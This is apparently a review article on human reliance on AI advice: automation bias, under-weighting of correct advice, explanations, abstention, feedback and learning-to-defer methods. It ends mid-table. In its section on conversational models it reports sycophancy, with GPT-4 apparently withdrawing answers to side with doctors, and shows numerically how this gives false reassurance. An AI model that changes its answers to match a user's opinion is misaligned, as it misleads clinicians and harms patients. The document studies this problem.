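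The researchers also grouped the radiologists' assessments by the effect double counting should have on them. Errors ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.22.

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
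| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing, which is why the advice seemed to have no effect on average. This model fits the data well, but the researchers did not register it before the experiment, so the fit does not count as a successful prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They worked out the best assignment for one condition, airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the program should handle nearly every case alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without the program's prediction.

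That advice depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who uses the program. The researchers suggest that training might correct these mistakes, but they did not test it. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Results also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the program than without it.

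### Accepting wrong advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, automation bias, which is a tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first. In most of the medical experiments, researchers planted errors in the advice to see whether clinicians would catch them.

In a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, 73% of their judgements were correct. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Each clinician saw three cases with biased predictions, according to AHRQ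 PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

The loss from bad advice was about four times the gain from good advice. If both effects held in a hospital, a program would do more harm than good once about one in five of its predictions was biased in this way. The clinicians were answering a web survey, not treating real patients, so the exact figure means little. But a program that is usually right can still make decisions worse overall if each error does much more harm than each correct answer does good.

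*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

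Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If that whole gap came from the three flawed cases, their accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from missing correct advice rather than from being misled by the errors.

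*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, sometimes with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency and sometimes without. When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

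A loss can exceed 100% on this measure. Suppose nurses working alone rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 100% loss would reduce the gap to zero, and a 120% loss would leave the nurses slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it. By the previous section's reasoning, a nurse and the algorithm together could have outperformed either alone, but the nurses didn't keep their own judgement in the cases where it was better. They could see the vital signs and laboratory results throughout, and in some conditions the software also highlighted data relevant to the patient's state. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the red bar displaying the prediction "roundly overwhelmed" the effect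 of these highlights.

### When only the label changes

In these trials, clinicians may have accepted bad advice because it came from an AI or because it was advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these two explanations. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a checklist marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too generous. The only other difference was whether the teachers read that a colleague or an AI system had given the score.

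When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair score by an average of about 1.4 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and about 1.6 if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the average error was about 1.9 points for a colleague's suggestion and 1.8 for an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance.

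The label therefore mattered, but its effect was smaller than the error teachers left uncorrected under either label. A teacher who accepted the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Even with a checklist that practically gave them the answer, teachers were still off by about half that much when the suggestion was harsh and about 60% of it when the suggestion was generous. Every teacher saw a suggested score, so some of the remaining error may reflect their own views of what the work deserved. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that experts reliably correct a colleague's mistakes but not a machine's.

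Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Statistically, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the AI because it seemed more able. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

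Asking experts whether they trust an algorithm is a poor way to predict whether they will rely on it. Megalokonomou says in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague and mostly did not want to use it, yet deferred to its harsh scores more. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

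### How one habit can produce both failures

Radiologists who give good advice too little weight and doctors who accept bad advice may be behaving in much the same way. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an algorithm 100 times in each of two experiments and switches to its answer in 40% of those cases, whether or not it is right.

| Algorithm is right in | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
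|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 disagreements | 48 | 8 |
| 20 of 100 disagreements | 12 | 32 |

Studies disagree about whether doctors rely on AI too little or too much, partly because the AI advice they tested differed in quality. Agarwal and colleagues used a real program that was better than most of their participants, so they would report that doctors rely on AI too little. Jabbour and colleagues and the Pakistani researchers planted errors, which would lead them to report too much reliance.

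Real experts are usually a little more selective than this doctor, as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were. Making them even more selective would remedy either failure, whereas telling them to trust algorithms more would reduce the 48 rejections in the first row but increase the 32 wrong acceptances in the second.

The weight people give to advice varies greatly between experiments, so a constant habit can't be the whole explanation. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists placed 50 mammograms in standard categories of suspicion after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study shifted their judgments much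 less. The mammography study began with ten correct suggestions in a row, to make the system seem credible. This may have made the radiologists rely on the suggestions more, the opposite of the effect that watching a model err had on Dietvorst and colleagues' participants.

### What makes each failure more likely

People who judge a case before seeing the advice seem to defer to it less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports an experiment in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it first. Other trials fit this pattern. Clinicians in Bentegeac and colleagues' kidney trial answered first and almost never gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. The physicians in Pakistan could consult the advice while working on the case, and flawed recommendations harmed their performance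 far more. The two trials also differed in their cases, models and kinds of error, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects experts against wrong advice, but it may also reduce the benefit of correct advice. The clinicians in the kidney trial also rejected many correct suggestions, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Experts probably need a stronger reason to abandon an answer once they have committed to it.

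The evidence that experts handle advice better when they can check it is weaker than one might expect. The teachers could have calculated the fair score from the checklist in seconds, and the nurses had the data that contradicted the misleading predictions. Experts can judge such advice on its merits only if they do check it, and a number presented confidently on the screen may make that seem unnecessary. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients. They don't think the nurses were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the software.

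Time pressure is a plausible cause of automation bias, but none of these experiments compared people who had plenty of time with people who had little. Experts can trust an algorithm too much or too little even without time pressure. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists still gave the program too little weight. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still accepted flawed recommendations. Goulas and colleagues suggest that pressure and fatigue in real work could make people rely more on an algorithm or more on their own judgement.

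The teachers deferred more to an AI only when it erred by being too strict. Something similar may have happened in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, where biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. Doctors might find it safer to accept a warning than an all-clear, but this isn't a general rule. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and its advice helped most in those cases. The misleading predictions also led the nurses to err in both directions, so that they missed emergencies and worried about stable patients.

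The studies disagree most about the effect of expertise. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, the very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time. Other studies found no such advantage for experience. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions, and clinical experience made no difference to how the doctors used them. Information about what other doctors had prescribed had no statistically significant effect, which would be surprising if experts generally discounted algorithms.

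Professional training also doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an algorithm's mistakes. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI misclassified patients, which misled doctors about whether a treatment worked. In one experiment, the doctors didn't notice that patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Lay people made much the same mistakes in an earlier study.

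Familiarity with technology may even make things worse. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on those who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this as one of the study's most striking results, but it is less certain than the main finding because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap.

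The results may conflict partly because skill at a task is different from knowing when one is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the program. They cite a later analysis by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from its advice. This would also explain why experts can make opposite errors, since a skilled radiologist who overestimates their own accuracy rejects good advice and one who underestimates it gives up correct answers.

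People may find it hard to learn from experience when to trust an algorithm, because good and bad influence can feel the same. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same reported less influence from the AI than either of these groups. Students in both groups could therefore tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

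## Presenting advice so that experts can tell good from bad

Experts who accept wrong advice or reject correct advice might do better if the advice were presented differently. Designers can change what advice experts see, when they see it, and whether they see any. The aim is for experts to accept correct advice more readily than wrong advice, but a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a design has achieved this.

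Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, the program is right in 70 of them, and the doctor accepts its answer half the time. A new screen design raises acceptance to 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. The doctor gains 14 correct answers and loses 6, so accuracy improves even though the doctor is no better at spotting the program's errors. If the program were right in only 40 cases, the same design would lead the doctor to get 4 fewer answers right.

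### Explanations

Many systems explain their answers, for example by listing the factors that counted most or highlighting part of a scan. These explanations often just make the advice more persuasive, although they are meant to help experts spot bad reasons and reject the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and a meta-analysis found that people performed no better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

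Mishra and colleagues then tested a more detailed display. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessment of each source. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments matched.

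When the assessments matched, participants who could see this followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. This may be reasonable outside the experiment, where agreement between two sources is often a good sign. It is more worrying that seeing a conflict between the assessments made no difference. Written explanations did improve accuracy, but apparently by making people follow an AI that was usually right, as the screen in the example above did.

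Explanations may help only when they make advice easier to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation. If a warning about a drug interaction names the drugs, a doctor can look them up. A highlighted region on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the spot is cancer. Easy checks don't guarantee good decisions, as the Greek teachers with their marking checklist showed.

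An explanation can also distract. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied counsellors at a public employment service who had a prediction model. They argue that when a model's reasoning conflicts with what a person already believes, an explanation draws attention to the disputed factor and away from other relevant ones. A counsellor might spend so long considering whether a jobseeker's age matters that they overlook the jobseeker's qualifications.

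It may be more useful to tell experts which facts an algorithm uses. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Listing the algorithm's inputs reduced this problem. Such a list would also have shown Dr. Parker whether PE-TER had used her patient's bleeding history.

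Explanations can also reveal problems with advice other than inaccuracy, if people look at them. Chan, in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers who used an AI's predictions of default on real $10,000 loans. Participants overrode the most profitable recommendation more often if an explanation showed that the AI marked borrowers down for being female or non-White. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that relies on explanations to help its officers catch discrimination therefore can't assume that the officers will want to see them.

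### Loan officers who noticed contradictions

Some of the best evidence for explanations comes from lending. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with a highly accurate algorithm. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about each applicant and whether they could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. In all four combinations, evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone.

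ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* presents this as a result of encouraging loan officers to question the AI. But Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains there that they did this by varying whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. Seeing the reasons made evaluators more selective about when to override the algorithm, and therefore more often right when they did, though they didn't disagree with it much more often. The gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

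The useful overrides mostly came when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors listed for it. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors. An evaluator can notice such a mismatch without knowing how the algorithm works. General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. Lu says the corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

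A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company gave a less favourable result. According to *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had either extensive information or explanations but not both. When they had both, they significantly reduced defaults. The researchers think the combination made evaluators rethink cases and connect the factors in the explanation with others the machine had overlooked. In both experiments, explanations helped people who had other facts to compare them with. Most laboratory participants have no such facts, which may be one reason their results are worse.

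### Showing confidence, and showing less

A program can also display how confident it is, so that experts know when to follow its advice and when to question it, but such displays made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. One reason may be that even a calibrated probability can be far off in cases where the clinician disagrees, as the running medical example showed. A clinician who disagrees with the program would learn more from a message such as "of past patients whom the program flagged and a clinician cleared, 20% had the disease". A hospital can display this only if it has recorded past disagreements.

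A single confidence figure also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A radiologist who sees "70%" can't tell whether the image is blurred or the shape is ambiguous, and only a blurred image is a reason to repeat the scan.

If experts misuse a detailed number, they may do better with less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who decided whether to approve simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision. One group had no AI, and one saw an AI's probability score. Three others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

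The group with the 50% threshold did best. It was 4 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than the group without AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with the full score. Seeing the full score therefore improved accuracy by only about 2 points over having no AI.

People can decide better with less information. Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but distrusts the program and approves only applicants it scores above 65%. If the officer sees exact scores, the officer wrongly rejects everyone between 50% and 65%. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the officer can't tell the weaker applicants in that group from the stronger ones. When applicants in the group repay 75% of the time on average, the group meets the officer's 65% standard, so the officer approves them all.

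Dreyfuss and Hoong proved that showing the program's exact score is best for someone who combines evidence correctly. For anyone else, under the paper's assumptions, a well-chosen yes-or-no signal is better, provided the designer knows what the person already thinks about the case. Designers rarely know this, so Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend setting the threshold where someone with only the program's score would change their decision. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a 5% chance of disease, and a clinician would see only whether the risk is above it.

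Simple signals had an advantage in this experiment because the loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI's score didn't already reflect. They should have followed the 50% signal every time, but the reported figures imply that their accuracy was about 6 points lower than if they had. A radiologist who knows that a spot is an old scar needs more detail than a simple signal gives, because that knowledge might outweigh a score just above the threshold but not one of 95%. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from simplified signals in a 2025 experiment in which online participants checked facts.

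### Answering first and forced pauses

Some designs require experts to record their own answer before they see the advice, or to wait before they can accept it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think about the case themselves. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2021 test by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance but required more effort. The trials described earlier suggest that doctors who answer first also reject more correct advice.

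Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program is right when the two disagree. Suppose a forced pause reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20%, and of correct advice from 70% to 60%. Over 100 disagreements in which the program is right half the time, the pause prevents 10 errors and causes 5. If the program is right in 80 of them, the pause prevents 4 errors and causes 8. With these numbers, the pause helps only if the program is wrong in more than a third of disagreements. So a pause that reduces errors with a mediocre program could increase them once the hospital buys a better one.

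Even if asking for the expert's answer first doesn't improve accuracy, it produces the records a hospital needs to find out whose judgement is better in which disagreements. The German screening program already works this way.

### Staying silent

Advice that contradicts an expert takes time to consider, and it can help only if it is right and the expert accepts it. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) therefore propose that a system withhold advice when its expected harm, including the time it takes from the expert, outweighs its expected benefit. Their method estimates how likely a particular expert is to be right and to accept the advice, so a system may give one doctor advice that it withholds from another.

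In a simplified model, an expert accepts contradicting advice with probability *a*, whether or not it is right, and the advice is right with probability *q*. Each contradiction then adds on average *a*(2*q* − 1) correct decisions. With *a* = 40% and *q* = 60%, that is 0.08, or one extra correct decision for every 12 or 13 contradictions. If each contradiction takes five minutes to resolve, each extra correct decision takes about an hour of the expert's time. That hour is well spent if the decision concerns a cancer, but not if it concerns a minor billing code. If *q* is below 50%, the advice does harm even if resolving contradictions takes no time.

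The 2024 paper tested its method on real data but simulated people's responses to advice. A system that sometimes withholds advice may also change how people treat the advice it gives. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available."

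The researchers then compared how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence made the self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. The others became less receptive, but that could easily be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who are confident in their own judgement tire of reconciling it with someone else's, and are more willing to listen when they are interrupted less often.

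This is promising for doctors who ignore good alerts, but the researchers chose the silences at random, so the advice that followed was no better than the advice the other group received. Self-rated experts accepted more of it anyway. A company could gain the same acceptance by describing its system as selective, even if its silences had nothing to do with accuracy.

The comparison may also make giving no advice look better than it is. On the two decisions where one group received no advice, the other group received a recommendation for a particular good option even if they had already picked an equally good one. Some of the difference may therefore come from sparing people a pointless suggestion. The "experts" were members of the public who rated their own financial skills highly, so professionals may respond differently.

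Experts also need to know what it means when a program raises no alert. The German program tags some of the scans without alerts as normal and leaves others untagged. A radiologist who took every missing alert to mean that the scan was normal would be too confident about the untagged scans.

### Feedback on outcomes

People can't learn when to trust an adviser unless they find out when the adviser was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only 10 included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn.

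The table gives the team's performance relative to the better of the human and the AI alone, in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse teamwork, while explanations with feedback were associated with apparent gains. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This pattern makes sense if people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. For example, a loan officer who sees the outcomes can discover that the algorithm tends to be wrong when it puts great weight on a recent change of address. Without that feedback, the officer can judge only whether the explanation sounds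 reasonable.

The evidence is still weak, because no experiment in the set compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, and only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues call the overall difference tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback on people's own performance may also help. The special issue's editors describe an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which managers could delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm. Telling managers how well they had done raised the share who delegated from 34% to 50%, apparently because many had been overconfident.

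High-stakes work seldom provides such lessons. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that physicians often don't find out whether their diagnoses were right. A patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital. A decision can also prevent the expert from learning whether it was right. For example, a judge who detains a defendant can't find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Cases to learn from may also be rare. The German program raised an alert for fewer than one woman in 100, and a radiologist who rejects an alert may have to wait years to learn whether the alert was correct.

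A hospital could instead train its doctors on old cases with known outcomes. Those cases would have to match the mix of patients in the clinic. If the training set had a higher share of disease cases, doctors would learn to trust the program too much when it alone flags a case, since such flags are right more often when more patients are ill.

### Models that give way

The way a conversational model talks is a poor guide to whether it is right, even though its ability to discuss a case seems to answer Kempt and Nagel's complaint that an AI system's output won't change no matter what reasons a doctor gives. Wolczynski and colleagues, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), note that developers mostly optimize AI systems to give an answer even when it is unlikely to be correct. They also cite a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that when a model expressed uncertainty in the first person, people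 looking up information relied on it less uncritically. Such wording helps experts tell good advice from bad only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong.

Models can also write a convincing case for more than one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the explanations in the abstention experiment, and in some of them it urged participants to switch from one good option to another. A doctor who finds a model's argument persuasive should therefore consider whether the model could have argued just as well for a different diagnosis.

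A model that can change its answer may change it merely because its user gave a different one. GPT-4 seemed to do this in Everett and colleagues' trial when doctors answered first. This tendency to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, removes disagreements without making the model or the user more likely to be right.

The running example shows how much information this destroys. Of 1,000 patients, the clinician and the algorithm independently clear 650, of whom 2 (0.3%) have the disease. The algorithm flags another 90 whom the clinician clears, and 18 of those have it. Suppose the algorithm is a conversational model, and the clinician objects to each of those 90 flags. If the model withdraws half of them, regardless of who is right, the two agree that 695 patients are healthy, but 11 of them (1.6%) have the disease. If the model withdraws all of them, the two agree on 740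 patients, of whom 20 (2.7%) have the disease. The rate is the same among patients the clinician clears alone, so the model's agreement adds no information and gives false reassurance.

A good model should change its answer in response to a relevant new fact, but not in response to the clinician's opinion. If the clinician mentions that the suspicious spot is a surgical scar, the model should lower its estimate, just as Elga would want his weather forecaster to revise a forecast after hearing about the seeded clouds. To find out what caused a change, a clinician can save the model's first answer before giving an opinion, then start a new conversation and add the fact about the scar without saying which diagnosis they favour. If the answer changes in the new conversation, the fact changed it. If it changes only after the clinician objects, the first answer is still the independent opinion,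 and the disagreement remains unresolved.

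## Assigning each case to a person or a model in advance

In all the designs in the previous section, the expert decides what to do with advice they disagree with. Deferral removes that decision by using a rule to assign each case to either the model or the expert before anyone makes a final judgement. Whichever gets the case decides it alone. Agarwal and colleagues favoured this arrangement after their chest X-ray experiment because an expert who never sees the model's answer can't wrongly accept it or count it twice.

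### The ideal rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, and consulting the expert costs *c* in the same units. If *c* is 0.05, the hospital would accept one extra error to save 20 consultations. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best possible system sends a case to the expert when

*chance that the expert is right − c > chance that the model is right*

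The rule compares the expert's and the system's chances of error on cases that look the same to the system. The expert may have information the system lacks, such as the patient's own account of their symptoms, but the rule accounts for it only through how often the expert is right on such cases. If some errors are worse than others, the rule compares expected harms instead.

In an invented example, a clinic has to classify 1,000 skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, and *c* is 0.05.

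| Kind of lesion | Cases | Program right | Doctor right | The rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles | 600 | 98% | 95% | Program |
| Lesions on scarred skin | 200 | 85% | 95% | Doctor |
| Unpigmented lesions | 200 | 65% | 55% | Program |

A lesion on scarred skin goes to the doctor, because the doctor's 95% minus 5 points is 90%, higher than the program's 85%. An unpigmented lesion stays with the program, because the doctor's 55% minus 5 points is 50%, lower than the program's 65%.

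The program alone would get 888 of the 1,000 right, and the doctor alone 870. The rule gets 908 right, which is still better than either after counting its 200 consultations as equivalent to 10 errors. The clinic would do worse if it instead sent the doctor the 200 lesions on which the program is least reliable. Those are the unpigmented lesions, and the doctor is even less reliable on them, so the clinic would get only 868 right, fewer than with the program or the doctor alone.

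Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, used a similar melanoma example to introduce learning to defer. They contrasted it with the older method of rejection learning, in which a model declines to predict whenever its confidence is too low. They proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person's expected error is the same on every case, which is rarely true of real experts.

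The rule needs less information than the Bayesian calculation for combining two opinions, because only one party judges each case and nobody has to estimate how often both are wrong together. But deferral uses only one opinion per case, and if the program and the doctor make different mistakes, their two opinions together may be more accurate than either one.

Deferral also can't pick out individual broken-leg cases. Suppose the doctor knows that one patient's ordinary-looking mole has doubled in size since the spring. The doctor can't use that knowledge if the program decides all cases with ordinary-looking moles. The system can only send the doctor the kinds of case in which such facts often turn up.

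### Learning the rule from past decisions

Clinics don't usually have a table like the one above, so they have to estimate the chances from records of past cases. Each record needs the information the system had, the expert's answer and the correct answer.

Madras and colleagues trained a model to decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, minimizing the total of the model's errors on the cases it kept and the person's errors on the others. They tested this on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. They had no suitable records of judges' decisions, so they trained a second model to simulate a judge and gave it a fact the first model lacked, whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime. The simulated judge was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary model.

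In one version, the researchers reversed 30% of the judge's predictions about defendants of below-average age, which made the judge less accurate overall than the model. The trained system learned to send the judge more older defendants and fewer younger ones, and the best such systems outperformed both the judge alone and the model alone. Rejection learning did worse at every rate of deferral. The experiment shows that a system can learn where a decision-maker is weak, but a real judge's weaknesses may be harder to detect than errors deliberately added for one age group.

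Training a system to make as few errors as possible is difficult, because a small adjustment to a model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it next. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "melanoma" and "harmless". The model divides a total of 100% among the three, and the loss for each training case is

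*−log(share given to the correct answer) − log(share given to "defer")*

with the second term included only if the expert got that case right. Training thus always pushes the model towards the correct answer, and also pushes it towards deferring on the kinds of case that the expert gets right.

Suppose the system cannot distinguish between lesions on scarred skin and assigns a probability of 85% to one answer and 15% to the other, while the doctor is right 95% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of consultation, the loss is lowest when the shares for the two answers and "defer" are in the proportions 85, 15 and 95. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. For an unpigmented lesion, the proportions are 65, 35 and 55, so the system answers by itself, and both choices match the ideal rule.

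Mozannar and Sontag proved that this always happens, and so call their loss *consistent*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to mean that a system whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value must also approach the performance of the ideal rule. Earlier losses for this problem lacked that guarantee, so a system could minimize them perfectly and still send cases to the wrong party.

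The guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule, and enough data to find the best one. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), researchers showed in 2023 that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks a further guarantee when the set of models is limited. Minimizing the loss may not find a model that would make no errors together with the expert, even if the set includes one. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues add that consistency does not indicate how much data a method needs. For a hospital with a few thousand records, the amount needed may matter more than how the method performs with unlimited data.

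A simpler method, which is also consistent, is to train one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) took a similar approach to diabetic eye disease. It estimated human and algorithmic error for each case and found that dividing the work this way could improve performance.

Mozannar and Sontag object that a diagnostic model can't specialize if it is trained separately from the rule for deferring to the expert. They imagine two groups of patients and a model that can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy. The expert diagnoses everyone in the larger group correctly. A model trained by itself on both groups fits neither. If it learns to diagnose and defer together, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. This advantage should shrink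 as models become more flexible.

### Adding a rule to a finished model

Hospitals mostly can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and manufacturers keep their code and data private. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a deferral rule that works without changing the software. Google funded the study and employed most of the team.

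CoDoC needs just three facts about each past case: the program's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how often the program and the clinicians are right about sick patients and about healthy ones. It then finds the range of scores in which clinicians do better, using a weight that the hospital chooses to balance sensitivity against specificity. New cases with scores in that range go to a clinician, and the program decides the rest.

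Few patients in a screening programme have the disease, so several ranges may fit the old records equally well but perform differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when the researchers had fewer than 1,000 records, but made almost no difference when they had plenty.

CoDoC was tested on the mammograms of 25,856 British women. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each scan, with a third opinion if necessary. CoDoC sent some women's scans through that procedure and let the diagnostic program decide the others.

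| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
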